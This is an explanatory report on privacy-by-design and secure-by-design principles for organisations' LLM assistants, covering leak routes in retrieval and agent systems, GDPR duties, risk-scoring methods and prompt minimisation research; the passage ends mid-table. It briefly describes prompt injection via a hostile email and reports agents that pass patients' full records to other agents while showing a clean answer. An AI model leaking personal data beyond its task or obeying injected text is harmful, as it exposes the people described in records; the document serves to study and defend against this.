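# Privacy by design and secure by design for large language models in organisations

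## The two principles and how an organisation's LLM system handles data

Privacy by design means building the protection of people's data into an information system's purpose, defaults and structure from the start. Secure by design means building a system on the assumption that someone will attack it. The design limits the damage an attack can do, the safe settings are on by default, and the maker is responsible for security. Both approaches build in protection before the first leak instead of adding it afterwards. Here, a leak is any case in which data reaches a person, system or store that should not have it, whether by accident or through an attack.

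Both principles are older than large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on text that produce text in response to text. Many firms have connected LLMs to their personnel files, customer databases and mailboxes so that staff can query them in ordinary language. Many people then reach many kinds of data through one program, which can repeat anything it has read.

### Privacy by design

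Privacy by design grew out of work on anonymity. In 1995 the Dutch data protection authority, the Registratiekamer, published a joint report with the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. In *Privacy by Design*, a speech he gave as European Data Protection Supervisor, Hustinx (2009) credits two deputy commissioners, Ann Cavoukian in Ontario and John Borking in the Netherlands, with a key role in the project. He recalls that their case studies showed that systems could do the same job with no personal data, or with much less of it.

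The method in the Registratiekamer's *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (1995) applies to language models almost unchanged. Working with the research laboratory TNO, the authority divided an information system into four elements: a stand-in for the user, a stand-in for the service provider, the services and a database. Across these elements, the system grants privileges, identifies the user, controls access, keeps an audit record and holds the user accountable, usually by billing them. For each of these five processes, the Registratiekamer asked whether the system needs to know who the user is. It concluded that an internal label is enough for identification, access control and auditing. Granting privileges sometimes requires a name but often does not. For example, a hotel guest can get into the pool by showing a room key. Accounting requires a name mainly when somebody has to answer for misuse.

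A designer who accepts this can protect people either by recording nothing or by recording nothing that identifies anyone. Hustinx traces the principle of data minimisation to this work. The principle is to collect, send, show and keep only the data that a stated purpose needs. On his account, privacy by design then grew out of minimisation and extended it from technology to the way organisations work. Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, Tom Wright, looked forward to "restoring privacy to pre-computer-era levels" in the office's *1995 Annual Report*. Fourteen years later, Hustinx found a disappointing lack of progress in practical use, which he attributed to weak incentives.

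By then Cavoukian had become Ontario's commissioner. Cavoukian (2009), in *Privacy by Design*, reduced the approach to seven principles:

1. Proactive not reactive, preventative not remedial: stop privacy failures before they happen.
2. Privacy as the default setting: a person who does nothing still has protection.
3. Privacy embedded into design: protection is part of the architecture, never an add-on.
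4. Full functionality, positive-sum not zero-sum: serve privacy and other legitimate interests together, without needless trade-offs.
5. End-to-end security: protect data from the moment of collection until its destruction.
6. Visibility and transparency: let outsiders verify that the system works as promised.
7. Respect for user privacy: put the individual's interests first, with strong defaults, proper notice and usable options.

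According to Cavoukian's later primer, also titled *Privacy by Design*, the world's privacy commissioners adopted a resolution in 2010 that invited authorities to write the principles into policy and legislation. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission made privacy by design one of its three recommended practices for online privacy, and the European Union later put a version of it into law as Article 25 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

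Engineers have been less happy with privacy by design. Its seven principles are aims and don't specify practical steps, such as which fields a programmer should delete. None of the seven headings mentions data minimisation, the working rule of the 1995 project, and some engineers have argued for starting with it.

### Secure by design

The engineering behind secure by design also predates the phrase. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* distinguished privacy from security in terms that are still useful. It defined privacy as the ability of a person or organisation to decide whether, when and to whom information is released, and security as the techniques that control who may use or modify a computer or the information in it. Under these definitions, protecting privacy is one of the purposes security can serve.

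The same paper contains eight design principles for protection mechanisms, three of which bear directly on LLM systems.

Least privilege means giving each user, program or agent only the permissions its task needs. Its main purpose is to limit damage, because an error or intruder can reach only what those permissions cover. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong.

Fail-safe defaults means denying access by default and listing the cases where it is allowed. This is safer because a mistake in a list of permissions shuts out someone who should have access, and that person complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets in someone who should not have access, and nobody may ever notice.

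Complete mediation means checking authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the user's rights may have changed.

They were modest about what such rules could achieve, because a secure system has to prevent all unauthorised use, and a designer could prove that it does only by anticipating every possible threat.

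Security agencies later adopted the phrase "secure by design". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance with American and foreign partners in April 2023, and CISA (2023) announced an expanded version that October. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* defines a product as secure by design if its maker built it to reasonably protect against malicious actors gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. Secure by default, which the agencies treat as part of secure by design, means that the protections work out of the box at no extra charge. CISA asks makers to take ownership of customers' security outcomes, be open about flaws and put senior executives in charge of the effort. It applies this guidance to makers of AI systems and models, and acknowledges that secure-by-design products will still have vulnerabilities.

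Between 1975 and 2023, technical advice on security changed less than ideas about who should be responsible for it. Saltzer and Schroeder addressed the designers of protection mechanisms, while CISA addressed companies that had been shipping weak products and leaving customers to patch them. A firm that rents a model and connects it to its own files is both a customer of the model's provider and the maker of the assistant its staff use. Only the firm can decide which records that assistant may search.

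### Where the two come apart

An organisation can satisfy either principle and fail the other. For example, an employer might keep every doctor's letter its staff have ever handed in, but encrypt the letters, require two-factor login, limit access to a handful of people and monitor the system day and night. Even if no intruder ever gets in, the employer has failed at privacy by design, because recording sick leave requires little more than dates, and an HR officer with valid permission can read ten years of diagnoses.

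A second employer records only names and dates of absence and deletes them after a year. It has limited the data it holds but has not secured it, because it keeps the list in a shared folder where anyone with the link can see which staff are away from home that week.

Cavoukian's fourth principle treats privacy versus security as a false dichotomy. She is often right, because data that was never collected needs no protection. Logging is the clearest exception. CISA wants products to supply high-quality audit logs by default, since investigators depend on them after an incident, while privacy by design favours keeping as little as possible about what people do. For the systems of 1995, the Registratiekamer's solution was to log an internal label instead of a name. That helps less with an LLM, because its logs hold free text that includes people's names.

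### One request, followed through the system

The following example is about an invented firm with 2,000 staff. Its internal assistant draws on HR, sales and email records to answer questions, and the firm rents the underlying model from an outside provider. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from the firm's documents and gives them to the model before it answers. The assistant is also an agent, an LLM system that calls tools, such as search, email or databases, over several steps.

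A sales manager tells the assistant that Daniel, who looks after eleven client accounts, is off sick until the 14th, and asks it to plan cover. The assistant needs the dates, the accounts and his colleagues' availability, but not the reason for his absence. However, Daniel's HR file contains a doctor's letter about an operation, and his mailbox contains a message to HR about the operation. The 1995 analysis was concerned with protecting the person using a system, but here the person with the most to lose is Daniel, who never uses the assistant and is only described in the records.

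The Registratiekamer observed that every line connecting two elements of a system is a potential threat to privacy, because identifying data can spread along it. In *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, Barberá (2025) applies much the same method to LLM systems, following the data phase by phase. The European Data Protection Board commissioned her study, though the views in it are her own. Most of the ways Daniel's diagnosis could leak are of kinds she lists.

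It can start with the prompt, which is what the user types. The manager may write that Daniel is "having his knee done". The task doesn't require this detail, but it now goes wherever the prompt goes.

The assistant next searches the retrieval index. Indexing software built this index earlier by cutting the firm's documents into passages and storing each one with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The search converts the manager's request into numbers in the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest, so a request about Daniel's sick leave can retrieve a doctor's letter about him. The index amounts to a second copy of the HR files. If it does not keep the permissions on the originals, the manager can receive passages from a file they have no right to open.

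The system then adds the fetched passages to the context, which is everything the model reads for one answer: the firm's standing instructions, the prompt, the passages and any tool output. The context has no barriers between passages, so the diagnosis can appear in any text the model then writes. A hostile email among the passages could do more harm through prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text in a document as an instruction.

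To get an answer, the firm sends the whole context to the model provider. Barberá notes that providers may log what they receive to find faults or improve the service, and may use it for training. At this stage, the doctor's letter leaks when the provider stores a copy, which is then subject to the provider's retention rules and accessible to its staff and subcontractors.

The assistant also makes tool calls. It looks up Daniel's accounts in the sales database and his colleagues' free hours in the calendar, and the model writes the text of each call. If it searches an outside staffing site for "temporary account manager, employee recovering from surgery", it sends the employee's health information outside the firm. Tools can also return more data than the task needs, such as clients' private phone numbers along with the account names.

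An LLM system's answer is the most obvious place where it can disclose personal data. An assistant may write a sound plan to cover Daniel's absence but include the reason he is away. If it also puts the plan in a shared calendar, everyone who can open that calendar can see the reason.

Some assistants have a memory, which stores notes from one session for use in later ones. A note from the manager's session can reappear in the spring, when a colleague asks why Daniel's accounts were reassigned.

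Finally, the firm logs prompts, passages, tool calls and answers so that engineers can trace faults. An engineer looking into a slow response can end up reading the doctor's letter, as can any outside monitoring company the firm employs.

Some firms split work between several agents, with one coordinating agent that hands parts of the job to the others. The messages between agents are another route for data. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a case from an audited healthcare system in which the scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, but its message to a second agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

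### Why one filter on the final answer cannot cover them

The common first response is an output filter, software that inspects the answer and blocks or edits it before the user sees it. Barberá notes that such filters range from simple scripts to additional LLMs. A firm can add one to a product it has bought without changing anything else, and it can catch the sentence about Daniel's operation in the cover plan, which may well be the leak that would embarrass him soonest.

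A filter on the answer checks only one of the eight places in the example. By the time there is an answer to inspect, the provider already holds the context, the staffing site has received the search, and the log may contain both. The filter also doesn't check any notes the assistant writes to memory.

A sentence about an employee's operation is proper in an answer to the HR officer who handles sick pay but improper in an answer to the sales manager. A filter that checks only the words cannot distinguish between these readers. It also misses health information phrased without medical terms, such as "He will be off his feet until March."

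El Yagoubi and colleagues measured how much leakage people miss by checking only the answer. They wrote 1,000 scenarios across healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, each with a vault of private fields and a smaller set of fields that the task requires. They counted a leak whenever a field outside the permitted set appeared in a channel. To detect these fields, they used planted marker strings, extraction of structured fields and a second LLM as judge. They ran the scenarios on five models and analysed 4,979 complete records of the agents' actions.

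When several agents shared the work, private data appeared in the final answer in 27.2% of runs, in the messages between agents in 68.8%, and in their shared memory in 46.7%. Overall, 68.9% of runs leaked through at least one of these channels. According to the abstract, output-only audits miss 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the percentage of all runs that leaked only through messages or shared memory (68.9 minus 27.2). Those runs are about three in five of the runs that leaked.

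Single agents leaked data in the final answer in 43.2% of runs. Splitting the work among several agents lowered that rate but moved much of the exposure outside the final answer, so an auditor who read only answers would mistakenly conclude that it had improved privacy.

El Yagoubi and colleagues apply data minimisation strictly, counting unneeded data passed between two agents of the same system as a leak even if no outsider sees it, and they present these rates as a proxy for potential harm. They instrumented seven channels but measured only three at scale, leaving tool calls, logs and saved files out of the main figures. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind current ones. Newer models may pass on less unneeded data, but a filter on the answer would still miss leaks through the other channels.

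The routes also leak in different ways, which makes a single detector harder to build. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) tested leakage through memory, retrieval and tools under one shared protocol. Attacks on memory scored close to the test's maximum. Retrieval leaked often but in fragments, and leakage through tools depended heavily on how much of the tool traffic an observer could see and on whose model was running. A detector tuned to recognise a complete HR record would probably do well on leaks from memory but miss many of the fragments from retrieval.

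An output filter falls short of the 1975 principles in two ways. It checks only one exit, whereas complete mediation requires a check on every access. It also blocks only what is on a list, so anything the list misses gets through unnoticed. Controls placed earlier protect more of the system. If the firm keeps doctors' letters out of the index, no search can bring Daniel's letter into the context, from which it could reach the provider, the tools, the memory or the logs. This does not fully protect Daniel, because the manager can still type the diagnosis into the prompt, and Daniel's own message to HR is still in the email records.

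## What law and official guidance require of organisations that deploy LLMs

European Union law governs whether a firm may put doctors' letters into an assistant's search index. The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), binds organisations in the Union that handle personal data and many elsewhere that serve people there. Breaking its rules on design, security or impact assessment can cost a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The other official documents on the subject interpret the law or give advice, and carry no fines of their own. They matter because regulators rely on some of them when judging a firm's choices, and because most are more specific than the law.

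### What the GDPR demands

Article 25 of the GDPR, *Data protection by design and by default*, imposes a duty of design and a duty of defaults. The design duty requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put the GDPR's principles into effect. The article's examples are data minimisation for a principle and pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with labels, for a measure. The design duty begins when the controller chooses how the system will work and continues for as long as the system runs.

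Article 25 of the GDPR qualifies the duty of data protection by design. The controller takes into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and how likely and how severe the risks to people are. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, leaves firms little room to use these factors to avoid the duty. Its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) define the state of the art as the progress in technology that the market currently offers, so a measure that was once adequate can become inadequate even if the firm changes nothing. A firm may choose the cheaper of two effective measures, but it cannot cite cost as a reason for having none.

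The duty of defaults in Article 25(2) is the more demanding of the two for an LLM assistant. The system may process only the personal data needed for each specific purpose, unless somebody deliberately changes a setting. This limits how much data the firm collects, how it uses them, how long it keeps them and who can access them. The measures must again be "appropriate", but Article 25(2) does not list cost or the state of the art as considerations.

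The duty also covers bought software. The EDPB expects a controller to assess such a product and switch off any function that has no legal basis or does not fit the purpose. If the example firm's assistant arrives with its memory turned on, the firm has to decide whether planning sales cover requires it. Old systems are not exempt, so the duty covers the firm's mailboxes even if they are older than the GDPR.

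The EDPB's example of a good default is a hospital where only the staff treating a patient can open the patient's file. Access widens when another department joins the treatment, and after discharge and billing it narrows to a few people who answer later enquiries. The EDPB also asks controllers to arrange work so that no single person needs all the data about an individual. An assistant that searches HR, sales and email through one account with access to everything goes against this guidance.

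Article 32, on security, has a longer history than Article 25. The EU's earlier Data Protection Directive had no exact equivalent of Article 25, and its nearest provisions had a pronounced focus on security, according to Lee Bygrave's legal analysis, *Data Protection by Design and by Default: Deciphering the EU's Legislative Requirements*. Article 32 continues that focus by requiring security appropriate to the risk, with much the same qualifiers as Article 25. It lists encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident and regular testing among the possible measures.

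Security that is "appropriate to the risk" need not prevent every leak. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a leak alone does not prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its security was adequate. For a firm that deploys an LLM assistant, test results and records of decisions are therefore nearly as important as the controls themselves.

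Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, particularly where it uses new technology. The controller must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, assess the risks to the people concerned and set out measures to address them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority before starting. Daniel's employer would almost certainly need an assessment. Its assistant uses new technology, processes health data and involves employees, whom regulators treat as vulnerable because they can seldom refuse their employer. Under guidance that the EDPB has endorsed, two such risk factors are usually enough to require an assessment.

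### Who answers for a rented model

A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf and only on the controller's documented instructions. When the example firm sends Daniel's records to its model provider, the firm is the controller because it decided to build the assistant and chose its purpose. If the provider only returns answers, it is a processor. If it also keeps the prompts to improve its model, it becomes a controller for that use because the purpose is its own.

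Barberá thinks that most hosted model services work in this second way, and that the firm and the provider may then be joint controllers. A firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers avoids most of this difficulty, because the model's maker usually never sees the data. With an agent, the firm is also responsible for what the system remembers and what it sends to outside tools. Barberá stresses that the roles depend on the facts of each case, so a contract that calls the provider a processor does not by itself make it one if the provider trains on the prompts.

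These roles determine who owes which duty. Article 25 does not directly address processors or software makers, and the EDPB holds the controller responsible for data protection by design even in the work its processor does. Article 32 binds both controllers and processors. If a vendor ships an assistant that stores every conversation indefinitely, and the firm using it keeps that setting although it has no use for the records, the firm has breached its duty of data protection by default, but the vendor has not as long as it acts only as a processor.

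The model itself may also contain personal data. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. A firm that deploys someone else's model should check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found that the developer broke the law. The greater the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the check should be. A declaration of conformity under the EU's AI Act helps but is not conclusive. The Act also imposes record-keeping duties on high-risk systems.

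The Opinion is much less useful on how to build an assistant. It describes data protection by design as "an essential safeguard" but does not analyse Article 25(1) or Article 35. It accepts that output filters can count in a firm's favour when an authority weighs the firm's interests against people's rights, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires.

Its most difficult passage for the example firm repeats a 2023 Court of Justice judgment against Meta. When a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one batch and cannot separate them at the time, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole batch unless an exception applies. A firm that indexes 2,000 entire mailboxes may be in that position, because some of them contain messages like Daniel's. HR can rely on an employment law exception to handle sick leave, but that exception probably doesn't cover a sales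 manager's assistant.

### Barberá's method, worked through

The EDPB launched the project behind Barberá's report at the request of the Croatian data protection authority. The report is not binding, and Barberá presents it as a supplement to the Article 35 impact assessment, not a replacement. But it is the most detailed of these documents on how to assess an LLM system.

The method starts with a map of where data goes and a list of warning signs, such as sensitive data, large volumes and vulnerable people. Engineers, security and privacy staff and, if possible, users then identify what could go wrong. They score the probability of each risk from 1 to 4 on seven criteria, including how often people use the system and how well trained its operators are, and average the scores. An average between 1.6 and 2.5 counts as low probability.

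They score severity on eleven criteria in the same way, with one difference. Seven of the eleven override the average, among them the sensitivity of the data, the number of people affected and whether anyone can undo the harm. The highest score on any of those seven sets the severity. A grid then combines the two results:

| Severity | Risk if unlikely | Risk at low probability | Risk at high probability | Risk at very high probability |
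|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very limited | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Limited | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Significant | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| Very significant | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high |

The organisation then decides whether to reduce, transfer (for example, through insurance), avoid or accept each risk. Afterwards it scores the remaining risk, records the result and keeps monitoring.

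Barberá applies this method to a company that sells kitchen equipment and wants a customer chatbot with access to its customer database. The scores are invented for illustration. The first of eight risks is a data breach caused by weak protection. Its seven probability scores average 2.14, which is low. Its severity scores average 2.27, which would count as limited and make the risk medium. However, some of the overriding criteria score 3, which raises the severity to significant and the risk to high. The same happens with the other seven risks.

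The company responds with encryption, limits on what customers can enter, approved sources for retrieval, output filters and automatic deletion, among other measures. Barberá then lowers the severity to limited and the risk to medium, which is still above what the company accepts, but does not give the new scores. To reach "limited", all seven overriding criteria would have to fall to 2 or below, including one that rates how the system affects a fundamental right. It's unclear how encryption would change that score.

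The override matters even more for the firm with Daniel's letter. The GDPR treats health data as a special category, and Barberá's table gives special categories the top score of 4. That makes the severity very significant whatever the other ten scores are, and the grid then rates the risk "very high" however unlikely a leak is. On this method, the firm can lower the rating by no longer using the assistant for doctors' letters, but not by adding access controls, filters or encryption.

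Such a scale gives a careful hospital the same rating as a careless one, which is a real defect when comparing systems that must hold health data. For a sales assistant that does not need health data, the scale points to the right remedy, which is not to hold it.

### What the security agencies ask

No single binding rule equivalent to Article 25 requires secure by design from every firm with an assistant. Article 32 requires security for personal data, and agencies and standards bodies provide the detail. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with partners from more than a dozen other countries. The guidelines are mainly for organisations that build a system on a model hosted elsewhere, as the example firm does.

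At the design stage, the agencies want the firm to teach its staff about threats specific to AI, work out how an attacker could use the system, and treat security as no less important than function and performance. If the assistant calls tools, the firm should also restrict the actions the model can trigger. During development, the firm should vet its suppliers, keep track of shortcuts it will have to fix later, and document its data, models and prompts. It should also protect these so that it can return to a known good version.

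Deployment involves protecting the servers and the model, preparing for incidents and releasing the system only after security tests, which can include simulated attacks. The firm also tells users about the system's limits and makes the safest settings the default. Once the system is in operation, the firm monitors its behaviour and inputs, delivers updates securely and shares what it learns. Monitoring inputs usually means keeping prompts, which is in tension with Article 25's limit on storage.

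The European standards body ETSI has since turned advice of this kind into a standard, EN 304 223. Its thirteen principles contain provisions assigned to roles such as developer, system operator and data custodian. Some provisions are mandatory for anyone who claims to conform, and the rest are recommended. The standard covers design, development, deployment and maintenance, and adds the end of the system's life, when the operator has to dispose of data and models securely. For the example firm, that would include the search index, which could easily outlive the project. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or a law refers to it.

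Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) drew on the standard for its 2026 guidance to public bodies, though other organisations can use the guidance too. *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* arranges seven principles over the same five phases and turns them into questions that a small organisation without AI specialists can work through. The questions include whether the project has stated which data the system will use and which are out of bounds, whether the owners of the data took part in the design, and whether the mitigations from the impact assessment are in the technical specification before development starts. In the example firm, the question about data owners would have given HR a chance to object that a sales tool doesn't need doctors' letters.

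NCSC-IE advises organisations to find out how a vendor handles data, where it keeps them, whether it trains on them and how fast it reports incidents, and to ask the same about the vendor's own suppliers. Contracts should include enforceable limits on the use of data for training. Organisations should define what counts as ready before testing, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the result. NCSC-IE calls all of this advisory, warns that following it does not prove compliance with any law, and refers organisations to ETSI if they want formal conformance.

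### Whether anyone can test "by design"

Enforcement decisions so far do little to clarify how the law applies to business assistants. In the closest case, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined the American company Luka €5 million in April 2025 over Replika, a consumer companion chatbot built on an LLM. An appeal was pending when the Garante announced the fine that May in *AI* (2025).

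Enforcement Tracker's *Luka Inc*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines, lists Article 25(1) among the grounds for the decision, alongside Articles 5, 6, 12, 13 and 24, which cover matters such as legal basis and what a company tells its users. One of the Garante's complaints was that Replika had no effective check on users' ages, although Luka said it excluded minors. The case shows employers that a missing safeguard can lead to a fine, but it does not explain how to run an index of HR files.

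Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz objected that privacy by design was vague before the GDPR existed. In *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011), they pointed out that several of Cavoukian's seven principles use the phrase "privacy by design" to explain what it means. A reader who does not already know learns nothing from those principles, and a company can claim to follow all seven while collecting whatever data it likes.

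"Engineering Privacy by Design" supports privacy by design and, like some other engineering work, argues that it should start from data minimisation. The paper demonstrates this approach in two systems, one for online petitions and one for road tolls. In the toll system, a device in the car calculates the fee and sends the operator only the total, with cryptographic evidence that lets the operator detect cheating without receiving a record of every journey. Because such a design takes expert work on one particular system, the paper questions whether general principles could replace that work.

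Jaap-Henk Hoepman's *Privacy Design Strategies* (2014) derives eight strategies from data protection law that are more concrete than slogans but less technical than cryptography. Four concern the data (minimise, hide, separate and aggregate), and four concern how the organisation deals with people and with its own rules (inform, control, enforce and demonstrate). Each leads to known design patterns. For example, an engineer applying "separate" might keep HR and sales records in different indexes.

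According to the EDPB, Article 25 of the GDPR prescribes no particular measure, but the controller has to show that its measures work, either with indicators such as error rates or by explaining its reasoning. This choice weakens the test, because a firm that would do badly on an indicator can write an explanation instead. Hoepman's privacy design strategies are still only verbs, such as "minimise" and "hide". They fix this weakness only if somebody can turn them into checks that a system can fail.

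To test the duty of defaults and the strategy "minimise", the example firm can invent an employee and file a fake doctor's letter that contains a nonsense word. A tester signs in as a sales manager and asks for sick cover in 100 different wordings. The firm records the model's whole context each time, not just the answer, and the test fails if the word appears even once. If the word never appears and the requests are representative, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence bound. With 2,000 such requests a year, that would mean about 60 exposures.

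A better check is to search the index itself for the nonsense word. If the firm excludes doctors' letters from the index, one search shows, without statistics, whether the exclusion worked for this letter. A control this early in the data's path is also easier to test. But neither check can establish whether a sales manager needs to know why Daniel is away. Someone has to decide that and write it down before the test can be meaningful.

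Article 32's duty of security, combined with the strategy "enforce", can be checked just as clearly. In the morning, a tester uses an HR test account to open a salary letter through the assistant. At noon an administrator moves the account to sales, and fifteen minutes later the tester asks for the letter again. The firm fails if the assistant retrieves any part of it. However, the firm chose the fifteen-minute limit itself. Article 32 requires only security "appropriate to the risk", and a firm that allowed a week would pass its own test. An auditor would have to challenge the time limit, and could do so only because the firm had committed to a number.

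The duty to assess impact is the hardest to turn into a check. Under "demonstrate", an auditor can compare the date of the signed assessment with the date on which the assistant first indexed real HR files, and the routes listed in the assessment with those in the running system, from prompts to logs. The firm fails if the assessment was signed late or omits a route. But it could still pass by listing every route and writing "low risk" beside each one. Only a person who understands the system can tell whether the firm made that judgement honestly, so on this duty Gürses, Troncoso and Diaz still have the stronger argument.

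## Data minimisation in prompts, retrieval and tool calls

Keeping doctors' letters out of the index is an example of data minimisation, which applies equally to the rest of the context and every tool call. Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing.

Nobody can apply that rule without first naming a purpose. Daniel's knee operation matters to an HR officer arranging a suitable desk for his return, but not to a manager planning cover. Article 5(1)(b) requires the controller to collect data for specified, explicit purposes. If the example firm writes down "helping staff with their work" as the assistant's purpose, it can justify fetching almost any record, whereas "planning cover for absent account managers" rules out fetching diagnoses.

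The word "adequate" also sets a lower limit. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to identify the minimum they need for the purpose and to hold that much and no more. If an assistant strips out Daniel's return date and then plans cover for the wrong week, it has too little data for its purpose.

### How minimisation differs from secrecy and anonymity

Data minimisation is separate from secrecy, which concerns who can read the data and is covered by Article 5(1)(f). It is also separate from the limit on how long an organisation may keep data, which is in Article 5(1)(e). The employer in the earlier example encrypted every doctor's letter, which kept the letters secret but did not minimise the data.

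With pseudonymisation, somebody keeps the key that links each label to a name. If a firm sends its model provider "Employee 7" instead of "Daniel", the data remain personal for the firm, because it can look up who Employee 7 is. Whether they are also personal for the provider is less settled. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the Single Resolution Board, the EU authority for failing banks, had sent coded comments from a bank's shareholders to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that such data might not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people, according to *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* on the trade site PPC Land.

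The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which do not relate to anyone identifiable. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 30 October, explain how to decide whether data qualify. The law firm Sidley, in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), summarises the draft's three tests: whether anyone can single out a record, link it to other information, or infer something about a particular person from it. A minimised prompt usually fails at least one. "Employee 7 looks after eleven accounts and is off until the 14th" describes one person, and anyone with the staff calendar can find out who it is. Minimisation reduces what a leak would reveal, but the firm normally still owes Daniel the GDPR's protections.

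### Keep, generalise or remove

Minimising a prompt means deciding how to treat each sensitive phrase in it. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) allows three options: keep the phrase, generalise it, or replace it with a label. For example, "New York" can stay, become "a city in the U.S.", or become a label that marks a location.

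Suppose the sales manager types: "Daniel is off until the 14th having his knee done, and he can't drive until June. Plan cover for his client visits." It is early May. The prompt has four sensitive phrases:

| Keep | Generalise | Remove |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel | an account manager | NAME-1 |
| until the 14th | until later this month | DATE-1 |
| having his knee done | having medical treatment | DETAIL-1 |
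| can't drive until June | can't travel for a while | DETAIL-2 |

A phrase can be hidden from the model and still appear in the answer. Software on the firm's side records which label replaced which phrase and puts the originals back, so when the model plans cover for NAME-1, the manager sees Daniel's name in the plan. Labels need some care, because a label such as HEALTH-1 would reveal to the provider that the missing phrase concerned somebody's health.

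### The formal statement

Zhou and colleagues write the problem as an optimisation:

maximise Priv(τ(x; a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)))) ≥ γ

Here x is the user's message, a lists one treatment for each sensitive phrase, and τ(x; a) is the rewritten message with those treatments applied. The model F answers the rewritten message, and the step R puts the original phrases back into the answer. Priv measures how much privacy the rewritten message preserves, Util measures how useful the restored answer is, and γ is the lowest acceptable usefulness.

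Zhou and colleagues fix the level of usefulness first, whereas other methods fix a level of privacy and get the best answer they can within it, or trade privacy against usefulness. Fixing usefulness first matches the GDPR's "limited to what is necessary", since a phrase is necessary if the task fails without it. But the formula does not limit harm. If a task cannot succeed without a diagnosis, the diagnosis stays, however sensitive it is, and the firm has to decide separately whether to run that task.

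Neither quantity in the formula has a natural unit, so the researchers replaced both with judgements. For open-ended requests, GPT-4o passed or failed the restored answer by comparing it with the answer to the original message. For questions with a fixed answer, the model had to answer the rewritten question correctly five times out of five.

A small model learned to rank privacy from 4,840 pairs labelled by a larger model. For each pair, it compared two versions of the same message and picked the more private one or rated them equal. On 150 pairs that people had also judged, it matched their judgement 71% of the time, rising to 89% where at least four-fifths of the raters agreed. Agreement fell below that level on more than half the pairs, so which version is "most private" is partly a matter of taste.

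### Freeze, then search

Each of the four phrases in the manager's prompt can be treated in three ways, so the prompt has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible versions. A prompt with ten phrases has 59,049. Zhou and colleagues use a two-stage search to avoid testing them all.

The first stage looks for phrases that have to stay. It tries removing or generalising each phrase in turn, leaving everything else as it was. If both changes make the answer fail, the search keeps that phrase unchanged from then on.

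The second stage begins with the most private version still possible. Phrases whose removal failed in the first stage start out generalised, and all others that aren't frozen start out removed. If the answer fails, the search queues every version that relaxes one phrase by one step, from removed to generalised or from generalised to kept. It then tests the most private version in the queue and repeats the process until one passes. If none does, it returns the original prompt.

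The first stage runs eight tests on the manager's prompt. Removing the name does no harm. Removing or generalising the return date produces a plan that stops in the wrong week, so the search freezes the date, leaving three phrases and 27 versions. Removing the operation passes, because the model still has the driving limit and plans no driving for Daniel. Removing the driving limit also passes, because the model can infer from the knee operation that he will not be driving.

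The second stage starts with all three phrases removed and the date kept. The prompt no longer shows that Daniel's movements are limited, so the model sends him to a client on the 15th and the test fails. If the comparison model ranks restoring "an account manager" as the least revealing relaxation, that version is tested next and fails in the same way. The next version restores "can't travel for a while" instead, and the plan works. The search ends after eleven tests instead of 81. The provider would need to read only that NAME-1 is off until the 14th and can't travel for a while.

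The second stage is necessary because testing one phrase at a time would miss cases like the knee and the driving limit, where either can be removed but not both.

However, the search cannot protect a live prompt sent to an outside provider, because the provider receives the original before the search finds the least revealing version. The search needs the model's answer to the original to judge rewritten versions, and its first-stage tests send nearly all of the original again. Zhou and colleagues use the search to measure what information a model could do without, as a benchmark for faster methods.

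### How much the models could do without

They ran it on 533 prompts from four datasets. Two held real conversations with chatbots, ShareGPT (176 prompts) and WildChat (139), and every prompt contained at least three kinds of personal detail. The other two held multiple-choice questions in medicine, MedQA (108), and law, CaseHOLD (110). Nine models answered the prompts. These are the results for seven of them, as the share of sensitive phrases that received each treatment:

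| Model | Removed, conversations | Generalised, conversations | Kept, conversations | Removed, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 98.0% |
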